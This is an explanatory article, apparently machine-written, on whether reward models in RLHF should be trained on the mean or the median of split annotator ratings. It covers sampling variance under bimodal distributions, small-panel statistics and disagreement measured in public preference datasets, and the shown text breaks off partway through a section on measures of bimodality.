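# Mean or median for split human ratings in reward modelling

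## What happens to annotators' ratings before a reward model learns from them?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, which is meant to track how good people would judge it to be. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train reward models on the judgements of annotators, who rate responses or say which of two is better. Annotators often disagree. When several of them have judged the same response, someone has to decide whether the reward model should learn from the average rating, the middle rating, the most common answer, or the whole spread. The choice matters most for split ratings, where the ratings of one response fall into two separate clusters, as when some annotators find it excellent and the rest find it terrible.

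When data pile up at both ends of a scale, the mean can be a steadier estimate than the median, even though introductory statistics courses usually teach that the median is safer because a few stray values can distort the mean. Whether this helps in choosing a training label depends on what the label is for.

### What a reward model is for

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Its developers then train it further on example answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains why developers rarely stop there. Good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom come down to one correct answer that a person could write. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

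In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators judge a language model's responses, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model replaces the annotators at this stage because paying people to judge every response generated during training would be too expensive. Developers can also use the scores without further training, by generating several responses to a prompt and keeping the highest-scoring one.

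Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the answer to a maths problem or test a piece of code. General conversation has no such check, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion Reward Models*, so it still depends on learned scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story, where no program can verify the creativity, pace or plot that count. Sensible people also differ on such tasks, so annotators tend to disagree most on the work for which developers most need a reward model.

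The usual reward model gives each response a single score, however much the annotators disagreed. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes such models as still the standard in RLHF. Small errors in that score can have large effects. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) warns that if developers push the language model hard towards high scores, even a slight difference between two responses' scores can greatly change how often the model produces each one.

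### Ratings and choices

Annotators may rate responses or compare them. To rate a response, an annotator scores it on a scale, commonly from 1 to 5. To compare, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls choosing between ratings and comparisons the largest decision in how to collect preference data. He reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information.

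Ratings and comparisons are easy to mix up because comparisons are often recorded as numbers too. A 5 on a rating scale scores a single response on its own. In a comparison, an annotator might mark 1 for "A is much better", 3 for a tie and 5 for "B is much better". A 5 on that scale means only that B is much better than A, and both responses may be poor.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a plain comparison may hide how strongly the annotator felt, while ratings are easy to combine but annotators calibrate them differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had each annotator rate two responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then say which was better and by how much. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings. But ratings on a five-point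 scale are too coarse to recover every comparison, since annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had received the same helpfulness rating.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers need some assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

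$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. By contrast, a reward model that learns from ratings returns scores on the annotators' scale, where 3.4 means something between "middling" and "good".

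### Where several judgements become one label

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides RLHF into four steps: annotators judge the responses, developers combine the judgements when more than one person has judged the same item, a reward model learns from the result, and the language model learns from the reward model. The second step needs an aggregation rule, which turns several annotators' judgements of one item into one training label. Coyne finds that the reasons given in technical reports for design decisions such as the choice of this rule are often partial or implicit, and sometimes absent.

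The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of ratings. The median is the middle rating when they are sorted or, by convention, the midpoint of the two middle ratings when there is an even number. The mode is the most frequent rating. Strictly, majority vote picks the answer that more than half of the annotators gave, but machine-learning researchers usually use the phrase for the most frequent answer, even if it falls short of half. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) uses it in that looser sense and calls it the most common aggregation technique in traditional machine learning.

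These rules can all give different results. For the ratings 1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 2.8, the median is 3, the mode is 1, and no rating has a strict majority. The mean makes sense only if the step from 1 to 2 on the scale is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5. The median requires only that the values have an order, and the mode works even for unordered categories.

Projects often combine a rule with some filtering. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of rated responses, used up to five annotators per response and kept only the three ratings that agreed most.

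The choice between mean and median applies to yes/no votes as well as rating scales, and therefore to comparisons. Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, where votes for A count as 1 and votes for B count as 0. If three prefer A, the votes are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.6, the share of annotators who prefer A, and their median is 1, the majority's answer. In general, with $k$ votes for A out of $n$, the mean is $k/n$, and the median is 1 if A has more than half the votes and 0 if it has fewer than half. In a tie, both are 0.5.

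Machine-learning researchers call this the choice between hard and soft labels. A hard label records only the winning answer, so a vote of three to two and a vote of five to nil produce the same training example. A soft label records the share of annotators who gave each answer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes hard labels as more common.

Accounts of current practice differ somewhat. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take the majority vote before training and treat the size of the majority as noise. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, examined several major open projects in which annotators gave graded answers, such as "much better" or "slightly better". The developers reduced these answers to a win for one side or the other, with ties as a third option in some projects,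 so a strong preference and a faint one each counted as one vote. Nobody then computed an average, but the training objective had the same effect as averaging the votes, so a project can use the mean without anyone having chosen it.

When only one annotator rates each comparison, there are no ratings to aggregate. Disagreement still appears in the data as conflicting answers to similar comparisons, and the reward model has to fit them all.

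### Five annotators and one response

Suppose five annotators rate a response 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean is 3.4, and the median, the mode and the majority's answer are all 5. If one annotator changes a 5 to a 1, the mean falls from 3.4 to 2.6, while the median falls from 5 to 1, the full length of the scale.

The median does not always jump like this. If all five annotators give either a 1 or a 5, there are six possible results:

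| Annotators who give 5 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

Each extra 5 raises the mean by 0.8. The median doesn't change until 5s become the majority, and then it jumps from the bottom of the scale to the top. This makes the median very stable when the ratings are lopsided but very unstable when they are almost evenly split.

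A distribution is bimodal if it has two peaks, and U-shaped if those peaks lie at the two ends of the scale with little in between. The ratings 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 are an extreme case, with nothing in between. Five ratings cannot establish the shape of opinion in a whole population. Nor can any number of yes/no votes, because each vote must be at one end or the other. Kagrecha and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that both have 60% approval. On a finer scale, answers about abortion might cluster at the extremes while answers about traffic cluster near the middle.

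A split also does not show why the annotators disagreed. The two who gave a 1 may have noticed a factual error that the other three missed, may have misread the instructions, or may hold a different view of what a good answer looks like. If they share a standard and so rate many other items alike, they form a camp, but a split on one item does not prove that camps exist.

### Reliability and the choice of target

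Developers care about five annotators' opinions mainly as a guide to what a larger population thinks, such as everyone who will use the model. The target of a sample summary is the population quantity it estimates. The mean of the five ratings estimates the population mean, and the median estimates the population median. Another five annotators from the same population would probably give somewhat different ratings. Sampling variance measures how much a summary would vary across such groups.

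This raises the question of whether a handful of annotators can estimate the mean or the median more reliably. The example favours the mean, since one changed vote moved it far less, but in a panel that splits four to one, a single change from 5 to 1 would leave the median unchanged. A fair comparison has to cover all the panels that might have been drawn, weighted by how likely each is. The result depends on how opinion is distributed in the population, and it can be calculated once that distribution is known.

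More data does not settle which summary developers should give to a reward model. Suppose they could ask everyone in the population, and found that 60% rate the response 5 and 40% rate it 1. There would be no sampling error, but they would still have to choose between a mean of 3.4 and a median of 5. Halpern and colleagues write that when annotators truly disagree, reward modelling "goes beyond statistical estimation". Developers are then deciding whose view the language model will follow, and to what extent.

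Coyne thinks the right choice depends on the annotators' role. If they apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge, disagreement is mostly noise and a single yes or no is often enough. The same is largely true when they judge plain matters of fact. If their ratings serve as evidence of what a community finds offensive, developers want to know the share who say yes, and a majority verdict discards most of that information. If annotators have some authority to decide as representatives of the public, majority rule is a natural starting point, but Coyne thinks the choice needs further moral argument.

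Low sampling variance therefore cannot justify an aggregation rule on its own. A rule that ignored the annotators and labelled every response 3 would have no sampling variance, but it would be useless. Similarly, the mean's steadiness is little help to developers who want the majority's verdict, because as more annotators are added, the mean in the example approaches 3.4 rather than 5. Reliability still matters once developers have chosen a target. If they want the majority's verdict and can afford only five annotators, they need to know how often those five will return the minority's verdict instead.

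## When is the mean a steadier estimate than the median?

Encyclopedia accounts of bimodal distributions say that the mean may be more robust than the median when data have two peaks, an exception to the usual advice about the median. They cite *Data Analysis and Regression* (1977), a textbook by Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey. The clear case is a U-shaped distribution, and the claim may fail when the distribution has one or more long tails, meaning a small share of values far from the rest. Whether it holds for a panel of annotators depends on what "robust" means, how even the split is, and how many raters there are.

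### What "robust" means

A steady estimate can mean one with low sampling variance across many shapes of distribution. In *John Tukey and Robustness*, Kafadar (2003) traces much of the field to Tukey, who argued in 1960 that statisticians should ask whether a method stays precise when data depart from the normal bell curve, as well as whether its stated error rates stay correct. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, credits Tukey and Mosteller with naming these two properties robustness of efficiency and robustness of validity. It describes the median as tending to have robustness of validity but not of efficiency, which means a confidence interval for the median will usually contain the true value as often as stated but may be much wider than necessary.

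Robustness can also mean resistance to corrupted data. The breakdown point of an estimate is the share of the data that someone could replace with absurd values before the estimate became absurd. It is 50% for the median and zero for the mean. Cook's explainer on robust statistics notes that almost half the values could be infinite without making the median infinite, while one infinite value is enough to ruin the mean. This holds even when the ratings have two peaks, so the median is always more robust by this standard. The standard matters less on a scale from 1 to 5, where one corrupt rating can shift the mean of five ratings by at most 0.8.

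People also call an estimate robust if it barely moves when one value changes. If one of $n$ ratings changes, the mean moves by $1/n$ of the change. The median moves at most to a neighbouring rating in sorted order, but in a nearly even split that rating may be at the far end of the scale.

So the claim credited to Mosteller and Tukey can be true of sampling variance and of sensitivity to one changed value, but never of the breakdown point. Sampling variance is the measure that matters for a small panel.

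### Why the median depends on the middle

Let $\sigma^2$ be the population variance, which is the average squared distance of a rating from the population mean. For $n$ independent raters, the sampling variance of the mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For the median there is a formula that holds approximately in large samples:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{median}) \approx \frac{1}{4\,n\,f(m)^2}.$$

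Here $m$ is the population median and $f(m)$ is the density at $m$, which measures how concentrated the ratings are near that point. The standard error is the square root of the sampling variance and gives the typical size of an estimate's error in points on the rating scale.

McGill University's *Asymptotic Distribution of Sample Quantiles* derives the median's formula in two steps. It first finds the share of the sample that falls below $m$. Each rating has an even chance of falling below $m$, so this share is close to one half, with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. It then converts an error in that share into an error on the rating scale. A small step of length $h$ away from $m$ passes over a share $f(m) \times h$ of the population, so the conversion divides by $f(m)$. Squaring the result gives the formula.

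With 100 raters, the share who fall below the population median typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points. The sample median therefore tends to land between the population's 45th and 55th percentiles. If most ratings are near the middle, those percentiles are close together and the error is small. If there is a gap in the middle, the 45th percentile may be in one cluster and the 55th in the other, so ordinary chance in who joins the panel can move the median from one cluster to the other.

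Gribkova, Wang and Zitikis (2025), in *Fundamentals of non-parametric statistical inference for integrated quantiles*, note that the mean's usual large-sample behaviour requires only a finite variance. The sample median, however, settles on one value as the sample grows only if the population has no gap exactly at the halfway point.

Putting the two formulas together gives a simple test. In large samples the mean is steadier whenever

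$$f(m) < \frac{1}{2\sigma}.$$

A normal distribution passes this test, since its density at the centre is about $0.4/\sigma$. The median's standard error is then about 25% larger than the mean's, as Cook notes. The mean can therefore be steadier than the median even when the distribution has only one peak. *Trimmed mean or sample median?* (Oosterhoff, 1994) reports a related result for trimmed means, which drop a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and average the rest. For symmetric data, they estimate the centre better than the median does unless the distribution has a sharp central peak.

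With bimodal data, there is no limit to how far the median's large-sample variance can exceed the mean's, because the density can dip in the middle. In a symmetric distribution with a single central peak, the median's variance is at most three times the mean's. A uniform distribution reaches that limit because it has the smallest variance of any such distribution with the same density at the centre.

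### Two U-shaped distributions

The arcsine distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 is the standard example of a U shape. Its density is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}},$$

which is lowest at 0.5 and rises without limit towards both ends. The mean and the median are both 0.5, so the two estimates have the same target. The variance is 1/8, which gives the mean a sampling variance of $0.125/n$. The density at the centre is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, which gives the median a sampling variance of about $0.617/n$. That is about five times as large, and the median would need about five times as many raters to match the mean.

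The U-quadratic distribution is worse for the median. Its density on the same interval is $12(x - 0.5)^2$, which falls to zero at the centre, so the formula for the median's variance would require dividing by zero. The median still approaches 0.5 as the sample grows, but much more slowly than it would if the density there were positive.

*Inference for Median and a Generalization of HulC* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2024) relates the error of the sample median to the share of the population near the median. If the share between the median and a point a small distance $h$ away is close to $M h^{\rho}$, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2\rho)}$, where $n$ is the sample size. In the ordinary case, $\rho$ is 1 and the error shrinks with the square root of $n$. For the U-quadratic distribution, integrating the density gives a share of $4h^3$, so $M$ is 4, $\rho$ is 3, and the error shrinks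 only with the sixth root of $n$.

With 100 raters, a typical error of 0.05 in the share below the centre corresponds to an error of

$$h = \left(\frac{0.05}{4}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.23$$

in the median, on a scale only one unit long. The root-mean-square error, which is directly comparable with the mean's standard error, is slightly smaller at about 0.21. The mean's standard error is 0.039. More raters help the median very little, because halving its error takes 64 times as many, against four times as many for the mean. In this population the median of 10,000 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 16.

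The sample median's distribution here also has two humps with a dip at 0.5, so the true value is one of the least likely places for it to land. Paul and Kuchibhotla point out that the usual error bars for a median assume a positive density at the true median and can mislead when that density is zero. *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) tested this by simulation, with samples of 100 to 1,000 from distributions whose density is zero at the median. Subsampling, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing the estimate on smaller parts of the data, failed to produce intervals with the stated coverage.

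The median's precision can be judged without using a density. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) defines $\gamma(\delta)$ as the smaller of two population shares, the share within $\delta$ above the median and the share within $\delta$ below it. The sample median can be off by more than $\delta$ only if the share of sampled ratings on one side is off by about $\gamma(\delta)$. For the U-quadratic distribution and $\delta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is 0.004. Estimating the median to within 0.1 95% of the time takes about 60,000 raters, while estimating the mean that precisely takes 58.

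In the extreme case, no fixed sample size guarantees an accurate estimate of the median. *Robust, sub-Gaussian mean estimators in metric spaces* (2025) constructs a population with two equal groups separated by a gap, plus a tiny third group whose centre lies in the gap. The two large groups balance each other, so the population median is the tiny group's median. If that group is one person in 10,000, a panel of 100 has about a 99% chance of including none of its members, in which case the panel contains no information about where the population median lies.

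### When one cluster is larger

All of these distributions are symmetric, with half the population on each side. Few real disagreements split so evenly, and the median quickly becomes a steadier estimate as the split becomes less even.

Suppose that ratings form two normal clusters, a larger one centred at 0 and a smaller one centred at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The last three columns of the table give the sampling variance multiplied by the number of raters, so that panels of different sizes can be compared.

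| Split | Population median | Population mean | Median, large panels | Median, five raters | Mean, any panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 86 | 12.3 | 5.0 |
| 55/45 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 26.5 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| 60/40 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| 70/30 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| 80/20 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| 90/10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

In large panels, the mean's advantage falls from a factor of 17 at an even split to about two at 60/40. At 70/30 the two are equally steady, and beyond that the median is steadier. By then the population median has moved out of the gap between the clusters and into the larger one, where many ratings lie close to it. The mean's variance changes little because it depends on the overall spread of the ratings.

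With five raters, the large-sample formula greatly overstates the median's variance at an even split, because a median of five cannot fall far outside the two clusters. At 70/30 the formula understates the variance, because there is still a 16% chance that at least three of the five raters come from the minority cluster, which puts the median there too. The mean is still steadier at 80/20, and the two are roughly level at 90/10. For the panel sizes that annotation projects can afford, the mean therefore has lower variance at much more lopsided splits than the large-sample result suggests.

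### How long tails reverse the result

The mean's variance depends on the squared distance of every rating from the centre, so a few distant ratings can inflate it. An extreme example is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve whose tails thin out so slowly that it has no mean or variance. The average of a thousand Cauchy values varies exactly as much as a single value. NIST illustrates this with 10,000 random draws from a Cauchy distribution centred at zero. Their median was −0.016, but their mean was 3.70, because the draws ranged from about −29,000 to 89,000.

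If the two clusters are Cauchy with scale 1 instead of normal, still equally large and centred at 0 and 4, the median's large-sample variance is about $62/n$. This is still high because the density dips between the clusters, but it shrinks with more raters. With 100 raters, the median misses the midpoint by more than about 0.5 half the time. The mean misses it by more than 1 about half the time, and would still do so with a million raters.

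When the ratings form a single cluster, even milder tails can make the mean less steady. In an example of Tukey's, 10% of the values come from a normal distribution with the same centre as the rest but three times the standard deviation. *Robust Estimation*, a survey of the field, reports that the mean's efficiency falls to about 70% and ranks the mean below the median, although the variance formulas give the two almost equal variances.

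The same contamination helps the median little when it falls in a gap between clusters. If 10% of each normal cluster has three times the usual spread, the figures at an even split become about 71 for the median and 5.8 for the mean. For the two to be equal, the stray ratings would need a standard deviation of about 31, nearly eight times the distance between the clusters. Unbounded scores could vary that much, but ratings on a scale with fixed ends could not. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of any population is at most 2, so the mean's standard error is at most $2/\sqrt{n}$.

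### Ratings from 1 to 5

The worst case for both the mean and the median occurs when half the population gives a 1 and the other half gives a 5. With an odd number of raters, one side must have a majority, so the median is either 1 or 5, with equal probability. Its standard error is 2, whether there are five raters or 5,001. The mean's standard error falls from 0.89 with five raters to 0.40 with 25 and 0.20 with 100.

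When a population splits unevenly between two ratings, its median is the majority's rating, but a small panel often has a different median. If 60% of the population would give a 5 and the rest a 1, the median of five ratings is 1 whenever at least three of the raters come from the minority, which happens 32% of the time. The next table shows other splits for five raters.

| Share of population giving 5 | Chance that the median is 1 | Standard error of median | Standard error of mean |
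|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| 60% | 32% | 1.86 | 0.88 |
| 70% | 16% | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 6% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The mean is steadier than the median below a share of about 85%, where their standard errors cross. Above that share, the median is steadier because it is almost always right.

Adding raters favours the median, though slowly when the split is close. With a 60–40 split, the median still has a 27% chance of landing on the minority's rating with nine raters and a 15% chance with 25. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 65 raters, and the median's standard error falls below the mean's only with more than 200. With a 51–49 split, a 5% error rate takes about 6,800 raters. *Instance-Optimality in I/O-Efficient Sampling and Sequential Estimation* (2024) gives the general rule for data with two possible values. If one value has probability $1/2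 + \varepsilon$, finding the median takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so making the margin $\varepsilon$ one-tenth as large requires 100 times as many raters.

The median can be unstable even when some raters choose the middle of the scale. If 45% give a 1, 10% give a 3 and 45% give a 5, the population median is 3. But the median of five ratings is 1 or 5 about 81% of the time, and the median of 101 ratings is still 1 or 5 about 31% of the time. How often real ratings look like this is an empirical question.

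A small panel's ratings also don't give much indication of how uncertain their median is. Paul and Kuchibhotla analyse a confidence interval for the median that works for any shape of distribution. At the 95% level, it needs at least six ratings to rule out any values. With six, it runs from the lowest rating to the highest, which is usually the whole scale when ratings are split.

### Panels with an even number of raters

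Zieliński's *Estimating Median and Other Quantiles in Nonparametric Models* proves that averaging the two middle ratings of an even-sized panel can give a very poor estimate of the population median. For any even sample size and any distance, however large, there is a continuous distribution for which at least half of all samples have medians that miss the population median by more than that distance, in the same direction.

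His proof uses a distribution with nearly all its values in two clusters of almost equal size, separated by a gap. The population median lies at the inner edge of one cluster. In some samples, both middle values fall in the other cluster, so the sample median is far from the population median. In others, the middle values fall on opposite sides of the gap, so their midpoint lands inside it, also away from the population median. Together, these two kinds of sample make up more than half of all samples. Stretching the scale can then make the error arbitrarily large.

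The median of a small sample can also fall far from the population median on a fixed scale from 1 to 5. Suppose that 51% of the population give a 5 and 49% give a 1, so the population median is 5. The median of four raters' scores is then 5 in 33% of cases, 3 in 37% and 1 in 30%. The most common result is therefore two points below the population median.

In Zieliński's distributions, the sample median approaches the population median as the sample grows, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. As a remedy, he suggests either picking one of the two middle values at random or discarding one observation and taking the median of the odd number that remain. The two methods are equally accurate by the measures he considers. A developer who wants a majority verdict and breaks ties at random therefore gains nothing by adding a fourth rater to the first three. If 60% of the population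 prefer one answer, a panel of three or four picks that answer 64.8% of the time.

### Errors in rank and errors in rating

All of these comparisons measure error in points on the scale, which favours the mean. *Use of the median in Physics and Astronomy* (2008) objects to this measure and proposes describing the behaviour of a sample median by its own median rather than by averages. It concludes that comparing standard deviations does not necessarily give a reason to prefer the mean.

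Zieliński measures the sample median's accuracy by where it falls in the population's ranking, so a sample median at the 60th percentile has an error of ten percentile points. The shape of the distribution doesn't affect this error. The median of five ratings has a root-mean-square error of 19 percentile points for every continuous distribution in his family, with or without a dip in the middle. A dip affects the error only when someone converts the ranks back into ratings.

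This defence of the median is reasonable for developers who trust only the order of the ratings and doubt that the steps between them are equal. It helps less when the label enters training as a number, because moving from 1 to 5 then changes the label by four points, even if only a few people caused the move. The result also assumes a continuous scale. When everyone gives either a 1 or a 5, there are no intermediate ranks for the median to take.

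### When the two estimates have different targets

In a symmetric population the mean and the median are equal, so the steadier estimate is the better one. In other populations they estimate different quantities. NIST's handbook gives the example of 10,000 draws from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. The mean was 1.001 and the median 0.684, and the handbook concludes that it is not obvious which better represents a typical value. The mean and median also differ in the two-cluster table. At 60/40 the population mean is 1.60 and the population median is 0.96, so the variances in that row describe the precision of estimates of two different quantities.

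When the panel is small, the sample mean can come closer to the population median than the sample median does, because the mean varies less. In the earlier population, where 60% give a 5 and 40% give a 1, a developer might want to estimate the population median, 5. The median of five ratings has a root-mean-square error of 2.25 around that target. The mean of five ratings has an error of only 1.82, even though it estimates the population mean, 3.4. In odd-sized panels of 23 or more raters, the sample median comes closer.

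Squared error rewards a compromise between the two sides, but that doesn't help a developer who only wants to know which side has the majority. When all the ratings are 1s and 5s and the panel has an odd number of raters, the mean is above 3 exactly when the median is 5, so both identify the same majority and make the same mistakes about it. The mean's lower variance helps only a developer who wants the label to reflect the size of the majority.

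## How often do annotators' ratings split into two clusters?

The mean's advantage over the median is greatest when opinion is split almost evenly between the two ends of the scale, so how much it matters in practice depends on how common such splits are. Datasets in which several people judged the same responses contain plenty of disagreement, but most have only three to five annotators per item, so it is much harder to tell how often that disagreement forms two clusters.

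### Disagreement in two public datasets

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined every annotator's answers in two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and recorded a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response separately, from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these ratings into preferences for about 12,000 pairs, including disputed items that the published dataset leaves out. They treated a one-point gap between two responses as a slight preference and a larger gap as significant.

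A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

A single dissenter can make a pair diverge, so these figures do not show that opinion is closely divided. If nine people in ten prefer response A and there are no ties, a panel of four will include both opinions 34% of the time. Larger panels are more likely to include a dissenter, so rates are hard to compare between datasets with different panel sizes.

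Disagreement over a pair also differs from split ratings of one response. One annotator might rate two responses 5 and 4, while another rates them 2 and 1. Both prefer the first response, so the pair does not diverge, but each response's two ratings are three points apart.

### Signs of clusters in individual ratings

Wang and colleagues, whose diffusion reward model predicts a spread of scores, looked for clusters in the same two datasets. For HelpSteer2, they used the ratings of each response, on a scale from 0 to 4. For MultiPref, they placed each annotator's preference on a scale from −2 to 2, with a tie at 0. In the table below, "wide or opposed" means that ratings were at least two points apart in HelpSteer2 and that annotators preferred different responses in MultiPref.

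| Dataset and quality judged | Wide or opposed | Separated clusters | Polarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 43.5% | 28.2% | 24.3% |
| HelpSteer2, correctness | 42.0% | 27.8% | 24.2% |
| MultiPref, overall preference | 45.6% | 37.2% | 11.4% |
| MultiPref, helpfulness | 42.8% | 34.4% | 9.9% |

Disagreement depended heavily on the quality being judged. In MultiPref, annotators agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of cases.

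For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues describe polarised items as those with "both low and high ratings". In describing their analysis, they do not specify which ratings count as low or high, or how large a gap separates two clusters. A natural reading is that the bottom two ratings are low, the top two are high, and clusters are separate if at least one unused rating lies between them. On that reading, the ratings 3, 5 and 5 contain separate clusters. In MultiPref, the polarised share is 11.4%, close to the 11% of pairs for which Zhang and colleagues found significant preferences on both sides. Polarisation there therefore probably means votes at both ends of the scale.

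These definitions affect how much we can conclude from the percentages, because a panel's ratings can include both low and high scores, or have a gap in the middle, even if the distribution of opinion in the population has only one peak.

### What three to five ratings can show

Suppose 10% of a population would give a response a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5. These ratings have a single peak, at 3. The next table shows how often small panels drawn from this population would still look split.

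| Raters | At least one low (1–2) and one high (4–5) | An unused rating between two used ones | At least one 1 and one 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | 55% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 35% | 15% |

For four raters, the chance of at least one low and one high rating is $1 - 2(0.7)^4 + 0.4^4$, or about 55%. The formula subtracts the chances of no low ratings and of no high ratings from 1, then adds back the chance of no low or high ratings, which was subtracted twice.

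HelpSteer2's shares of polarised and clustered responses are lower than most of the corresponding figures in this table, so its actual ratings are probably less scattered than this example. In a narrower population, where 60% choose the middle rating and 20% choose the rating on each side of it, panels would contain both low and high ratings 19% of the time with three raters and 31% with four. HelpSteer2's 24.3% falls between the two, so it could arise even if no response had two peaks in the population. If "low and high" meant only the two extreme ratings, 24.3% would be harder to explain with a single peak in the middle, but a population spread evenly across all five ratings would still produce such panels 31% of the time with four raters.

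Even a very divided panel can come from a population whose ratings have only one peak. Suppose that 60% of a population would give a response a 5 and 10% would give it each of the other four ratings. The only peak is at 5, but a random panel of five people would give two 1s and three 5s about 2% of the time, or for about 200 of every 10,000 such responses. A search for split panels in a large dataset will therefore find some, and the researcher cannot tell from the ratings alone which of them reflect two peaks.

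Small panels also miss real splits. If 80% of a population would give a 5 and the rest a 1, three raters will all agree 52% of the time. The share of panels that look split could therefore be higher or lower than the share of responses on which opinion is split.

This uncertainty affects the size of the mean's advantage more than its direction. In the first population above, which has a peak at 3, the standard error for five ratings is 0.61 for the median and 0.49 for the mean. The mean's advantage is much smaller here than in a 60–40 split between 5 and 1, but developers who care only about sampling variance can still prefer the mean without first showing that a response's ratings have two peaks.

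### Measures of bimodality

Researchers have devised many statistics to detect two peaks, but most need far more ratings than reward-modelling datasets provide. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, describe the bimodality coefficient, which statistical software has offered for decades:

$$BC = \frac{s^2 + 1}{k + \dfrac{3(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings, $s$ is their skewness (how lopsided they are), and $k$ is their excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest and low when the values form two equal groups. Both $s$ and $k$ are corrected for sample size. A uniform distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.555, and analysts take higher values as a sign of two peaks.

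Skewness also raises the bimodality coefficient. Pfister and colleagues constructed a set of 100 values with one peak and a long tail, which the coefficient wrongly classified as bimodal. This set scored higher than a similar set with two peaks.

The coefficient is less reliable for small panels. With three ratings, the formula divides by zero. The ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 score 0.29, well below the threshold. A very large panel with the same 40–60 split would score 1, the maximum. The ratings 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5 score 0.46, so a five-person panel with one dissenter scores higher than one that is almost evenly split.

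Another measure, the normalised distance from unimodality, works directly on the histogram of ratings. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) use it in *Are we chasing ghosts?* to study disagreement about toxic and hateful comments. In a histogram with one peak, the bars never get taller as you move away from the tallest bar. The measure takes the largest rise from one bar to the next in that direction and divides it by the height of the tallest bar. The ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 score 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and two equally tall bars with a gap between them score 1.

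This measure ignores the distance between peaks, so the ratings 3, 5, 5 and 1, 5, 5 both score 0.5. The ratings 1, 3 and 5 score 1, the maximum, even though no two annotators agreed. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos note that the measure is undefined for two annotators and arguably of little use for three. With four annotators, it is above zero exactly when at least one rating between the lowest and highest given is unused, which would happen in 39% of panels from the population that peaks at 3. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) points out that a flat histogram scores zero, so ratings spread evenly across the scale get the same score as complete agreement.

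Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, argue that tests of bimodality become unstable with about five ratings. They propose an opposition index that uses only the shares of low, middle and high ratings:

$$\text{Index} = 2 \times \min(P_{\text{low}}, P_{\text{high}}) \times (1 - P_{\text{mid}})$$

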